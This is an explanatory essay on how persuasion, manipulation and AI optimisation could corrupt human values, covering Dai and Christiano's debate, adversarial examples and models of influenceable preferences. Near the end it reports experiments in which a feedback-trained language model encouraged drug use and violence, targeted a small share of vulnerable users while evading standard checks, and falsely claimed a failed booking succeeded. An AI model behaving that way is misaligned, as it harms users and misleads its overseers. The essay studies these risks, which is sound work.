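# How persuasion and outside pressure could corrupt human values during deliberation about the long-run future

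## What it means for values to be corrupted, and why it matters for the long-run future

The values of a person or group are corrupted when they change, or fail to develop, in ways that sound deliberation would not have produced. Philosophers and AI safety researchers worry about this because people may one day have to decide what humanity's long-run future should be for, and by then manipulation, bad arguments or competitive pressure may have altered their values. They might not notice, since people with corrupted values still feel that they are pursuing what matters. Artificial intelligence could strengthen the pressures on people's values, but it could also help people think better.

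In this debate, values are the things someone cares about for their own sake, such as a child's welfare, fairness, or the glory of God. Beliefs about the world are different, although a new belief can change behaviour as much as a new value can. For example, a man who gives up meat after learning how farms keep pigs may have cared about animal suffering all along. Deliberation is thinking, learning and talking with others to work out what to value and what to do. Persuasion is any attempt, fair or unfair, to change beliefs, values or actions through communication. Manipulation is the narrower category of influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, though philosophers dispute exactly where it begins. Value drift is change in values over time that nobody chose, and it isn't necessarily bad.

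Three hypothetical people hold values at forty that they would have laughed at when they were twenty. The first joined a church after ten years of reading its defenders and critics, arguing with both, and spending time in congregations she did not join. The second moved to a city where he knew nobody and accepted a dinner invitation from a friendly group. He then went on weekend retreats with little sleep and no phone, where older members taught him to treat every doubt as a weakness in himself. He now gives the group his salary and cares about its mission more than anything else. The third wanted fame and travel at twenty and now wants a garden and a quiet house. She never decided to change, and no one talked her into it.

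The recruit's values were corrupted and the convert's were not because of how each came to hold them. The convert tested her reasons against the best objections she could find, while the group kept objections away from the recruit and made him ashamed of his own. Corruption can't be identified by persuasion, creed or insincerity, since other people persuaded both of them, both could end up in the same faith, and the recruit is sincere too. The gardener's values drifted, but nothing went wrong unless she lost something she would have kept had she thought about it.

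Manipulation does not always corrupt values. A con man might trick someone into a concern for the poor that she would have reached anyway by honest thought. Values can also be corrupted without a manipulator, as when nobody around a child ever raises a certain question, so she never forms a view that she would otherwise have come to hold. Whether values have been corrupted depends on what sound deliberation would have produced, which nobody can observe directly.

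### Why the long-run future raises the stakes

Societies have held bad values before and later dropped them. Bad values do the most damage when later people cannot correct them. Lock-in is a state in which nobody can any longer revise some values or institutions. Introducing a podcast interview with the philosopher William MacAskill, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours warned that a bad practice left in place now "may be with us forever". MacAskill has since come to think that lock-in could happen soon. In 2025 he summarised *Persistent Path-Dependence*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, under a headline saying that the future's trajectory could soon "get set in stone".

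Space settlement is the standard example of a choice that might be final. A research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), treats spreading to the stars as a possibly irreversible decision of immense importance. Delegating decisions to AI is a less dramatic way a society might reach a final outcome. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill described a society that hands more and more of its decisions to AI systems, while a handful of companies determine how those systems use their discretion. He expects the character of these systems to affect how people start reflecting on big decisions.

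*Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* describes two ways to improve the far future: making humanity more likely to survive, and making the future more valuable if it does. Value corruption threatens the second, because a civilisation could survive every catastrophe and then spend a very long time pursuing the wrong things.

MacAskill and Toby Ord, also a philosopher at Oxford, proposed the long reflection as a way of making such choices well. In an early statement of the idea, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing. It would then hold off from settling the stars, or from building civilisation in one particular way, while perhaps ten billion people debated what is of value. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) includes the reflection in a three-phase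 strategy, which *What is existential security?* sets out: reach safety from existential catastrophe, reflect, then achieve humanity's potential. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022), Ord hoped for a final answer about the best kind of future, whether that means the moral truth or the view people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If reason could not settle every dispute, he would look for the future that best reconciled the remaining views. Guesses at how long this should take range from centuries to a million years.

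Ord's case for waiting starts from the view that humanity has grown powerful without growing wise to match. He told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, that he broadly shared this diagnosis with the astronomer Carl Sagan. He put the existential risk this century at about one in six, which is high enough that safety comes first. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, he said that people don't need to discover the fundamental nature of goodness now, so long as they avoid the worlds that are clearly among the worst.

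This is a sensible order of priorities, but it leaves the hardest question to later people and assumes they will be able to reason about it. Safety from extinction does not give them that ability. A population could be perfectly secure physically but have damaged judgement, and then reflect for ten thousand years from a bad starting point. In remarks that MichaelA collected, MacAskill suggested that AI systems should do moral philosophy, supply arguments and perhaps create new moral experiences, while people keep the final say on right and wrong. Those arguments and experiences could further damage people's judgement, and then having the final say would not protect them.

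Some critics doubt that careful reasoners will be in charge. Lukas Gloor, whose essay appears in the same collection, argued that if wise and modest altruists control the future, they will already have averted most of the bad outcomes, so the cases to worry about are those in which events pass a point of no return before such people have any say. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, thinks the long reflection would be very hard to reach and sustain, because many groups would have to give up short-term gains for it. MacAskill now treats it as one version of a broader aim he calls viatopia, a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He argues for this aim in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). It still depends on good reasoning, as his provisional list of what such a society might need includes collective deliberation in which better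 arguments win out over time.

### Where the problem came from

In 2018, much AI safety research concerned machines that might pursue the wrong goals. That year Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, wrote a series of posts about what he called "human safety problems". Machine-learning systems tend to behave well on inputs like those in their training and often badly on others, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more reliable. He worried that AI systems built to help might accidentally corrupt their users' values, for instance by changing people's circumstances faster than their moral thinking could adapt. He also worried that people might deliberately use AI to manipulate others' values for their own advantage.

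Dai expected the attacker to have the easier job in that contest. Someone who trains an AI to manipulate can measure success by checking whether the target now accepts the intended value or has started acting in the manipulator's favour. A defender has to build something that tells manipulation apart from useful information, and it is unclear what would count as success.

Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, agreed with much of this, including that some inputs lead people to behave badly. He wrote that deliberating "correctly" is hard, "and much harder than manipulating values". But he disagreed with Dai about how much priority the problem deserved. Dai put the existential risk from well-motivated AI corrupting human values above 20%, assuming superhuman AI arrived within twenty years of subjective time, which passes faster than calendar time once AI speeds up thinking. Dai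 considered this risk comparable to the risk from AI with bad motives. Christiano guessed that work on the problem would do about a tenth as much good as work on the motives of AI systems.

Christiano nonetheless outlined a case for worrying. Human values may depend so heavily on their environment that the change within one generation could reduce the value of the future by half. He thought it plausible, at perhaps even odds, that AI will accelerate such change far more than it accelerates our understanding of how to prevent it. The case also requires that people can reach a better understanding and that having it would make a difference. He was wary of an argument that needs so many steps to hold. He also thought people already knew roughly how to protect values in well-controlled conditions, by decoupling, his term for keeping the results of deliberation independent of who is winning a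 competition. He suspected that the main obstacle in practice was that most people do not care whether their values drift.

Dai could not see how that last point fitted with a low estimate, and he was right to ask. Indifferent people will leave a remedy unused, which should raise the expected loss. Dai suggested that Christiano might instead be estimating how much of the loss extra effort could prevent, which would make the two claims compatible.

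Christiano and Dai also disagreed, more fundamentally, about what a corrupted value gets wrong. Christiano normally described the problem by saying that society's values will evolve and that people have preferences about how they evolve. Dai thought this took a side in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about. He pointed out that mathematicians want true beliefs, not just beliefs that change in ways they prefer. If values can be correct or mistaken in a similar way, corruption could mean losing the truth for good. Otherwise, it means ending up with values that one would not have wanted to acquire. Dai considered this a smaller loss, because the future would at least still serve values that its people hold. He objected that Christiano's wording assumed this milder possibility when nobody can yet rule out the harsher one.

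Dai and Christiano were closer on what to do next than all this suggests. Dai estimated that about twenty people worked full time on AI motivation and, as far as he knew, none on value corruption. Christiano was happy with a ratio of about ten to one, which would have meant about two people working full time on value corruption.

### Why an obedient AI does not solve it

Alignment research often aims at AI that does what its user wants. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 research agenda, frames the problem as creating agents whose behaviour accords with the user's intentions. Christiano likewise used "aligned" for an AI that tries to do what its user or developer wants. Such an AI would plainly be better than one with hostile aims of its own, but this target takes the user's wants as given. If someone has come to want something harmful, an aligned AI helps them get it.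 Dai objected to Christiano's definition on these grounds.

Obedience also doesn't determine how an AI affects its user. If the recruit asks his AI for the strongest possible case for the group's doctrine, it will comply, and the better the case, the more committed he becomes. The group's leaders, too, can order their own obedient AI systems to find more recruits.

Christiano's approach to training AI illustrates the limit because it involves two groups of people. Supervisors train the system to be helpful, and members of the public then use it to get what they want. Developers can select supervisors, teach them and guard against their mistakes, but they cannot replace the public with trained experts, because the system exists to serve what the public wants. Careful work on the supervisors can therefore produce a reliably helpful AI without making its users any harder to corrupt. In a 2021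 essay that drew heavily on his exchanges with Dai, Christiano wrote that he did not think alignment in his sense addressed the problem of persuasion, and that he was not sure the problem had any clean answer.

In the remarks that MichaelA collected, MacAskill considered ordering an obedient AI to work out what is right and then do it, as a way around the user's flaws. He is sympathetic to moral realism, the view that moral questions have true answers, but he called the idea "quite a reckless thing to do" because it would close off options that people ought to keep open.

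### Protecting values without freezing them

The simplest way to protect values from corruption would be to stop them from changing, but that would also lock in any moral errors they contain. MacAskill observed that Aristotle was morally serious and in many ways ahead of his time, yet defended slavery on the ground that some people's good lives required it. Kant was an early champion of universal democracy, but Wiblin and Harris note that he also ranked the races by moral worth and thought women had no place in civil society. Protecting either man's values from all change would have preserved these views too. MacAskill thinks it extremely likely that people today are making errors just as grave.

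Isolation fails for a related reason. Dai considered cutting off all outside contact, including contact with other people, who might be speaking for someone's AI. This would keep manipulators out, but it would also badly stunt a person's moral development, because people need critics, as the convert did.

Openness to moral change does not guarantee that values will improve. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked MacAskill whether a long reflection might be dangerous if past moral progress was a lucky random walk, since a thousand more years of change could undo it. MacAskill replied that moral change is not generally a random walk, because many forces act on what people believe. That is fair, but some of those forces corrupt values. The same ambiguity affects his argument in *Viatopia* that any utopia people design today would look abhorrent to their more enlightened descendants. Descendants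 with corrupted values would also find it abhorrent, so this reaction counts against present ideals only if the descendants really are more enlightened.

MacAskill prefers to fix a process for deliberating and leave the outcome open. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* reports his comparison with the US Constitutional Convention, which he thinks locked in a way of deliberating that left room for experiment. Such a process is a better target than any particular set of values. But a process that is open to good arguments is also open to persuasive bad ones. Value corruption is hard to guard against because the protection has to distinguish between kinds of change.

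Changes in values can go wrong in four main ways. Well-meant help may expose people to situations or arguments that their judgement cannot handle. Someone who stands to gain may manipulate them. Years of one-sided schooling, propaganda or companionship may shape their values without any single act of deceit. And competition may favour values that help people win, whether or not anyone would have chosen those values on reflection.

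## Unfamiliar situations and persuasive but wrong arguments

An AI's help could corrupt a user's values without anyone intending harm, even if the AI does only what the user asked. The essay *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests that the bigger dangers of persuasive technology may come after developers have solved alignment in a narrow sense, if people still lack the philosophical competence to avoid the technology's bad effects.

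### How help can go wrong

Dai expected that if people gain power or meet new situations too quickly, their values might stop applying or give answers that are close to random. He imagined someone playing a game on a very powerful computer who discovers that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. May she shut the game down? Does it help to save it first, even if she never plans to resume it? What if she can't save it but could recreate the same creatures from a short random seed, or if identical copies of the game are running elsewhere in the galaxy? Most people have no settled reaction to the later questions. Refusing ever to shut the game down is not a safe default, since it might waste resources that could do more good elsewhere.

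In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares people's intuitions about familiar cases to training data. Philosophy extends a concept from those cases to less familiar ones, and sometimes revises the verdicts on the familiar cases, as when someone who thought eating meat was fine decides it is wrong. This work is slow, and an AI that speeds up technology without speeding up philosophy leaves people less time for it.

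An AI may also invent options that part of a person's motivation cannot resist. Dai had in mind more powerful versions of addiction to video games and social media. He granted that new technology would produce new addictions anyway, but expected AI to help people invent them faster than it helped people learn to handle them. Temptation alone does not change what someone values, because a man who can't stop playing may still wish that he could. His values are at risk once he stops wishing that, or stops thinking about what else he might want. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Dai's posts for his newsletter, described a society where everyone is always on pleasant drugs with no side effects. He thought it unlikely that anyone there would check whether this was what they had wanted.

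A search for what people like can go wrong even if no option is addictive. Suppose a woman asks an AI to plan the best possible life for her. It drafts millions of plans, predicts how much she would approve of each, and shows her the one with the highest score. Her approval may be a decent guide to what is good for her among ordinary plans. But a plan can get the top score either by being good or by appealing to some error in her judgement, and a longer list is more likely to include a plan that she greatly overrates. Training an AI on its users' approval can have a similar effect without any explicit search. Dai suggested that many ineffective charities already exploit a mistake of this kind, in the part of the mind that judges how much good a gift does. Their founders need not intend this, since charities whose appeals happen to exploit the mistake will raise more money.

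Finally, an AI could give its user a moral or philosophical argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Engineers can test a bridge, and a computer can check a proof, but there is no comparable test for most claims in ethics. If developers ask philosophers to grade an AI's arguments, they reward it for convincing philosophers, whether or not the arguments are sound. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than any human within the lifetimes of people alive today, and calls it plausible that such systems will not be reliably truthful. The paper's main concern is that people would then lose their grounds for believing what arguments have convinced them of, even when those arguments are sound. If an AI can argue equally convincingly for a claim and for its opposite, finding one argument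 convincing is no evidence that its conclusion is true.

### The comparison with image classifiers

Dai based his worry on two known weaknesses of machine learning. An image classifier is a program that takes the colour values of a picture's pixels and returns a category, such as "lion" or "race car". Developers train it on many labelled photographs, adjusting it until its answers match the labels. It may still fail on pictures unlike those photographs, a problem researchers call distributional shift. Google Research's *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016) notes that rules an AI system learned on a factory floor may not be safe enough for an office.

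The other weakness is that a classifier can fail on pictures that look ordinary. An adversarial example is an input designed to make the classifier fail. The usual method starts with a photograph that the classifier classifies correctly. A program calculates which small change to each pixel would most raise the score of a wrong category, makes the change, and repeats. The picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier now puts it in the wrong category with high confidence. Random changes of the same size usually wouldn't affect the classification.

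The standard defence is to produce such examples during training and teach the classifier the right answers. This fixes many of the known failures, but a new kind of search can find others. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) examined four classifiers trained this way. The best of them labelled 79.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 62.3% under an attack that could change each colour value by at most 4 steps on a 255-step scale. The researchers then searched for pictures on which two of the classifiers sharply disagreed, and asked 60 people which of the two categories fitted each one. On the pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier, each classifier matched people's choices about half the time, no better than guessing. The majority view of other participants predicted a person's choice about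 86% of the time.

Vision scientists have directly studied whether people have adversarial examples of their own. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) proposes the "crocodile conjecture" that they do not. Refuting it would require showing that a small change to any picture, say of bananas, can make people see any other thing chosen in advance, such as a crocodile. There was already some evidence of a weaker effect. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that when people had little time to look and both available answers were wrong, altered images pushed them towards the answer the attacker intended.

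Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found a much larger effect. They showed people each picture for a fifth of a second and asked which of nine kinds of animal it was. Changes designed with an ordinary classifier hardly affected the answers. Changes of the same size designed with a hardened classifier stopped people from naming the original animal about 90% of the time. When the researchers designed changes to suggest a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance. In follow-up tests, the changes disrupted people's answers about equally at viewing times from a tenth to eight tenths of a second.

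This nearly refutes the conjecture, at least for brief glances and a short list of animals. It is less clear that the viewers were mistaken. If a program has painted faint dog-like features onto a picture of a frog, "dog" may be a reasonable answer. The experiments also tested only perception, and misreading a picture for a moment doesn't change what a person cares about. Still, they are evidence against assuming that human judgement is exempt from this kind of failure just because it copes well with everyday noise.

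### Why many attempts are worse than one

Even a very reliable judge becomes unreliable if enough bad arguments compete for her assent. Suppose that she wrongly accepts any given bad argument with probability q. She rejects it with probability 1 − q, and if her verdicts are independent, she rejects all of n bad arguments with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore

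1 − (1 − q)^n.

Suppose a judge misjudges the strength of arguments by random, normally distributed amounts, and accepts a bad argument only when the error in its favour is more than three standard deviations above her average error. Her chance of accepting any one bad argument is then q = 0.00135, or about one in 740. Her chance of accepting at least one is about 0.1% after one bad argument, 1.3% after ten, 13% after a hundred and 74% after a thousand. A judge who makes this mistake a tenth as often reaches 74% after ten thousand.

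A person would not read a thousand arguments for the same conclusion, but an AI could test them on a model of her and show her only the most persuasive one. Gaziv and colleagues did something like this for vision. They designed pictures using only a classifier, with no data from human subjects, and the pictures still changed which animal people reported seeing. To do the same with arguments, an AI would need a comparably good model of someone's moral judgement, and success with animal pictures does not establish that it could have one.

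Because the formula assumes the arguments are independent, it can overestimate or underestimate the risk. If the thousand arguments are all rewordings of one fallacy, a judge who sees through one will see through the rest, and her risk stays close to 0.1%. People may also differ in how easily they are fooled. In an extreme case, one person in 740 would accept any argument on the subject and everyone else would accept none. The average error rate would be the same, but a thousand arguments would fool no more people than one. The risk would rise faster than the formula implies if an AI learned from its failures, because its later arguments would be better than its first. The judge could also grow more suspicious, but only if she saw the failures.

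The calculation also leaves out good arguments, which people need to hear. Suppose that ten of the thousand arguments are sound and that the judge accepts half of the sound ones. She will accept five sound arguments and, on average, 1.3 bad ones, so about a fifth of the arguments she accepts are bad. If only one of the thousand is sound, the share rises to nearly three quarters. The danger is therefore greatest where good arguments are rare, as they may be on questions that philosophers have disputed for centuries.

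A designer could reduce the risk by having the AI search less, for example by stopping at the first plan or argument that seems good enough. An AI that considers fewer candidates will run into fewer freak errors, but it is also less likely to find an excellent plan or argument.

### Can people tell when they are out of their depth?

Shah thought the analogy was weaker than it looked. People can also reason slowly and explicitly, with some awareness of what they do and don't know, and he expected this to let them notice when something was wrong. He conceded that quick, intuitive value judgements would be "horribly wrong" outside present-day environments. But explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike those in which humans evolved, whereas classifiers fail on pictures that barely differ from their training images.

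Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, and that people feel confused when the two conflict, but he doubted that this was enough. Both can err in the same direction, as when someone wants a conclusion and finds reasons for it, or one can be so confident that it overrides the other. Even someone who notices her confusion may not know which choice is safe. Dai thought the check might usually work against other humans, but he did not expect it to withstand an AI searching much harder for weaknesses. He offered Nazism, cults and conspiracy theories as possible cases of it failing even against humans. With enough time and friendly people to talk to, explicit reasoning might reach correct judgements, but perhaps only for the few who are especially good at it.

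Shah came to agree, on balance, that extremely persuasive but wrong arguments probably exist. He also mentioned that adversarial images tend to fool classifiers of different designs, so consulting several classifiers mostly does not help. If persuasive arguments work the same way, asking a few friends for a second opinion would add less protection than it seems to.

Shah's reply also requires that something set off the alarm, and Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, argues that helpful AI may not. People constantly monitor what others tell them for reasons to doubt it, such as hesitation, incompetence or an obvious interest in the outcome. Giving fluent and attentive help takes a person knowledge and effort, so it is evidence of those qualities in the speaker. An AI produces such help with almost no effort, so its fluency is not the evidence it would be in a human expert. The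 AI also has no visible stake in being believed. Maynard presents this as a hypothesis and acknowledges extensive evidence that people usually resist attempts at mass persuasion. He adds that much of this vigilance is learned. People became sceptical of advertising during the twentieth century, and they may learn to discount a fluent AI as well, provided that they get the chance to find out when it was wrong. They will often get that chance with factual claims, but may never get it with moral arguments.

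Christiano questioned what the comparison added to the claim that some inputs lead people to behave badly. He pointed out that the remedies are quite different. Developers can repeatedly retrain a classifier on its failures because they know the right labels, but no one can do that for a person's values.

Dai answered that the analogy had made him trust people less. He used to think that human judgement had something like software bugs, which cause bad behaviour in rare cases. He now thought that people probably behave sensibly only in a small range of possible situations, and badly outside it.

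The experiments with pictures support only part of that. Classifiers and people both cope well with random changes and fail on carefully chosen ones. This suggests that errors lie close to familiar cases, where a search can find them, which is enough to make AI-selected plans and arguments worrying. Dai's worry about sudden power and novelty needs a stronger claim that these experiments don't support, namely that judgement is poor in almost all unfamiliar situations. The better evidence for that claim is how little people have to say about cases like the evolved game creatures. Christiano is right that the analogy offers no remedy, but it does give a reason to be more suspicious of a conclusion produced by a powerful search than of one that someone stumbled on.

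### Can values be mistaken at all?

A commenter on Dai's posts questioned whether a person's values can be wrong in the way a classifier can. A classifier is wrong when it disagrees with what people see in the picture. Unless there is an objective morality, there is no similar outside standard for calling someone's preference for one strange future over another a mistake. The commenter also expected to be indifferent between two completely alien situations, and thought that anyone who talked him out of his indifference would probably be changing his beliefs about the situations.

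Dai admitted that he had no formal answer, but he thought some values are clearly more arbitrary than others. A concern that someone learned as a child in familiar situations, or can justify by deep philosophical reasons, is more plausibly hers than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting her brain. Reactions that she extrapolates at random to alien situations seem more like the second kind, and Dai saw no reason for an AI to treat them as her real values and maximise them. He accepted part of the point about indifference. People seem to apply their values to their mental pictures of a situation, so they may be unable to evaluate one that is too alien for anyone to picture.

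The objection often fails even without an appeal to objective morality. Suppose an argument convinces a woman on Tuesday that her duties to her parents are an illusion, and on Friday a friend shows her that the argument used the word "duty" in two senses. She was wrong on Tuesday by standards she already held. Another commenter argued that either people can never identify such errors, so the problem is hopeless, or they can, so their complete values were never vulnerable. But people may act on an error before they identify it. If the woman had cut her parents off on Wednesday, she might have found the mistake too late, and a civilisation could likewise find its mistake after making an irreversible choice.

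The objection is stronger when no settled standard exists, as with the game creatures. In such cases, Dai would use philosophical reasoning to find out whether there is a right way to extend people's values, or an objective morality that answers the question. But this relies on the same ability that a persuasive bad argument exploits. More recently, Dai wrote in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that defending against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the question of what it means to do philosophy well. Judging by progress in comparable fields, he thought this could take at least several decades.

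### Gut reactions as a safeguard

A commenter called cousin_it told Dai that he held the opposite view. He thought that reflection leads people in all directions and is unsafe, while basic instincts keep them in check. For example, a man may conclude from a grand theory of society that he should kill a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, while instinctively feeling that killing so many people is wrong.

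Dai replied with the example of the game creatures, arguing that people can't trust gut reactions far outside the narrow range of cases in which they developed. He agreed that reflection often goes wrong, but saw no alternative to learning to do it better. He later suggested using intuition and reflection as safety checks on each other.

Both examples are fair, because the arguments in them would justify different kinds of act. The theory of the golden age may be new, but revulsion at mass killing rests on long experience. A gut reaction is useful evidence when an unfamiliar argument is used to justify a familiar kind of act. It is much weaker evidence about whether someone may delete a saved copy of a digital creature, because nobody has experience of such acts.

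The earlier calculation shows how much a check like this could help. Suppose the judge's gut feeling leads her to reject nine in ten of the bad arguments that her reasoning accepts. If the two kinds of error are independent, the chance that she accepts at least one of a thousand bad arguments falls from 74% to about 13%. But if she wants the conclusion to be true, her feelings and her reasoning may fail together, and the risk could stay close to 74%.

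Letting gut reactions veto arguments can also block moral progress, which has often felt wrong to the people living through it. The notes to one Forethought podcast raise the worry that selecting against moral conclusions that seem "weird" to humans could lock in something mediocre. Aristotle's contemporaries might well have rejected the abolition of slavery on that basis. When a choice can wait, a strong gut reaction is better treated as a reason to delay and look for a flaw in the argument than as proof that there is one.

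## AI systems that shape the preferences they are trained to satisfy

A bad argument can persuade a person by exploiting standards she already holds. An AI that deals with her for months can also win her approval by changing those standards. If she comes to want things that are easy to supply, the AI will earn high ratings from then on, even if her earlier self would have hated the result.

An AI system can change the preferences it is trained to satisfy without anyone planning it. Suppose a video service trains its recommender to maximise viewing time, so that the recommender becomes more likely to repeat choices that were followed by long viewing. Some viewers who see a few angry political clips acquire a taste for them and watch for longer over the following weeks. If training credits the early clips with the later viewing, the recommender will show more such clips to similar people, even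 if it has no concept of a taste. Changing what viewers want can increase viewing time, and nothing in the training discourages it.

Chatbots trained on their users' ratings face the same pressure. *Risks from AI persuasion* expects a milder outcome, in which training naively on customer feedback produces systems that reinforce people's current beliefs and lock in their misconceptions. This outcome still matters, because values can also go wrong by failing to develop.

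### Which preferences should count?

Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, usually assumes the standard of success never changes. The designer describes the world as a set of states and the system's options as a set of actions, then specifies the probability of each next state and a reward function that scores every step. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score.

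Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop the assumption of a fixed standard. In their model the score also depends on the person's state of mind, θ, and the system's actions can change θ. If sₜ is the state of the world at step t and aₜ is the action, a designer might tell the system to maximise

Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ),

which scores each step by the person's state of mind at the time. Putting her initial state of mind, θ₀, in place of θₜ would score every step by the preferences she started with. The symbol covers beliefs and moods as well as values, so a change in θ need not be a change in values.

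In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can either show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob or leave him alone. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later exposure at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will convert him whenever it has more than two steps. They call such a case "normatively ambiguous" because no single policy is best under every set of preferences the person could come to have.

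### A worked example

Suppose a woman can do either W or G on each of ten days. By her present values, a day of W is worth 6 and a day of G is worth 2. After one day of G, her values change so that each further day of G is worth 10 to her. Without the AI system, she would do W every day and her values would stay the same.

- Ten days of G, scored by the values she holds each day: 2 + (9 × 10) = 92
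- Ten days of W, scored the same way: 10 × 6 = 60
- Ten days of G, scored by her initial values: 10 × 2 = 20
- Ten days of W, scored by her initial values: 10 × 6 = 60

A system that maximises her satisfaction day by day will steer her to G, which scores 92 against 60 for W, while a system that keeps to her initial values will leave her with W, which scores 60 against 20 for G. Both calculations are correct, and they differ only in whether they add up the scores she gives each day or the scores her initial values give.

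How far ahead the system plans also matters. Over n days G scores 2 + 10(n − 1) and W scores 6n, so they tie at two days and G scores higher from the third day on. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that a system that maximises scores as they come in, and plans far enough ahead, will permanently change a person's preferences if the changed person's long-run average score can beat the best average available to the unchanged person. Limiting how far ahead the system plans doesn't prevent all such influence, because some of it raises the score immediately. Clickbait increases engagement today and reduces the viewer's trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will keep choosing it.

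Two different stories fit these numbers. In one, W is an evening with friends and G is a gambling app. The woman has a low opinion of the app at first, but after a day of using it she is hooked and would rather gamble than do anything else. In the other, W is watching television and G is a course in ancient Greek. She expects to be bored and goes only because the system keeps suggesting it, but she comes to love it.

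Most people would want the system to keep her away from the app and nudge her towards the Greek. But the options, the scores and the effect of each choice on her values are the same in both stories, so any rule that uses only these facts must treat the two alike. Carroll and colleagues pair Bob with Diana, whose case has exactly the same mathematical structure. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges, including the ones she gets when tired.

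Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on the model leaving out facts that could matter, such as whether G works by compulsion. But they doubt that designers could write down everything that matters morally, and a chatbot is used in far too many situations for anyone to write a special rule for each. Even with a fuller description, someone would still need a separate test for which facts make a change of values legitimate.

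### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose. In the worked example, an objective that favours G permits the gambling, and one that favours W forbids the Greek.

| Objective | Whose values score the plan | Result in the example | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she holds on each day | G, 92 to 60 | Rewards the system for making her easier to satisfy |
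| Final reward | Those she holds at the end | G, 100 to 60 | Ignores every objection she had beforehand |
| Initial reward | Those she holds at the start | W, 60 to 20 | Locks in her starting values, mistakes included |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have held each day without the system | W, 60 to 20 | Gives up on helping her do better than she would have alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she holds each day, but the system may not alter how they develop | W | Rules out good influence along with bad |
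| Myopic reward | Today's, ignoring the future | W, 6 to 2 each day | Allows influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | A set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Someone must decide which values are correct |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to hold; each must rate the plan at least as well as having no system | W, because her initial values rate G 40 points lower | Often permits only inaction |

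The final reward objective constrains the system least. The system would favour G even if there were only one day, since the changed woman would look back on that day and rate it at 10. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training chatbots on human preferences resembles this objective, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them. Flattery and false confidence can then earn a good rating.

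Initial reward looks safer, but the result depends on when the designer records the person's values. If the designer records the woman's values a day late, after she has tried the app, the system will keep her gambling and will try to draw her back if she later wants to stop. Optimizing for initial reward can also make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet although he would hate the life. A system that optimized for his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

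ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguously desirable", is the paper's own proposal. Among the plans that pass its test, the system must pick one that can't be improved by one set of values without becoming worse by another. If Greek scored 7 instead of 2 by the woman's present values, and by her later values it also scored higher than television, the system could recommend it. The proposal therefore allows a tutor to teach people what they already want to learn, but it doesn't cover education that people value only once they have had it, which moral growth often needs.

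None of the eight distinguishes the app example from the Greek example unless a designer first decides which values should take priority. Carroll and colleagues don't see this as hopeless, because people often help friends whose preferences are changing, and mostly do it acceptably without a general theory.

### What models learned from simulated users

The conflict between scores also appears in simulations. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), an earlier paper that Carroll co-wrote, tested recommenders on simulated users. A recommender trained without safeguards scored 7.49 by the users' current preferences and −0.08 by their initial ones. Penalising shifts in preferences lowered the first score to 5.28 and raised the second to 6.21.

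*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment on a small language model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round the model held conversations, another model gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down as a user might, and training made the well-rated replies more likely. Within a few rounds the model was encouraging drug use and violence among users who wanted encouragement. When its booking tool failed, it claimed to have booked the ticket.

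The researchers then arranged for only 2% of the users in therapy-style conversations to reward bad advice. The model learned to recognise these users from cues about their character, encouraged their harmful habits and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found nothing unusual, and a developer who checked the model's average behaviour would also have missed the problem.

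These experiments show what training can teach a model, but they can't show how people's values respond, because all the users were simulated. Another AI model wrote the gullible users' characters, following the researchers' instructions. Developers now train chatbots on much more than ratings, including written principles, although human feedback remains central.

### Sycophancy and moral judgement

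The best-studied effect on real people is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It usually satisfies a wish users already have, to be in the right. It can harm their values by keeping them from hearing objections that might have changed their minds.

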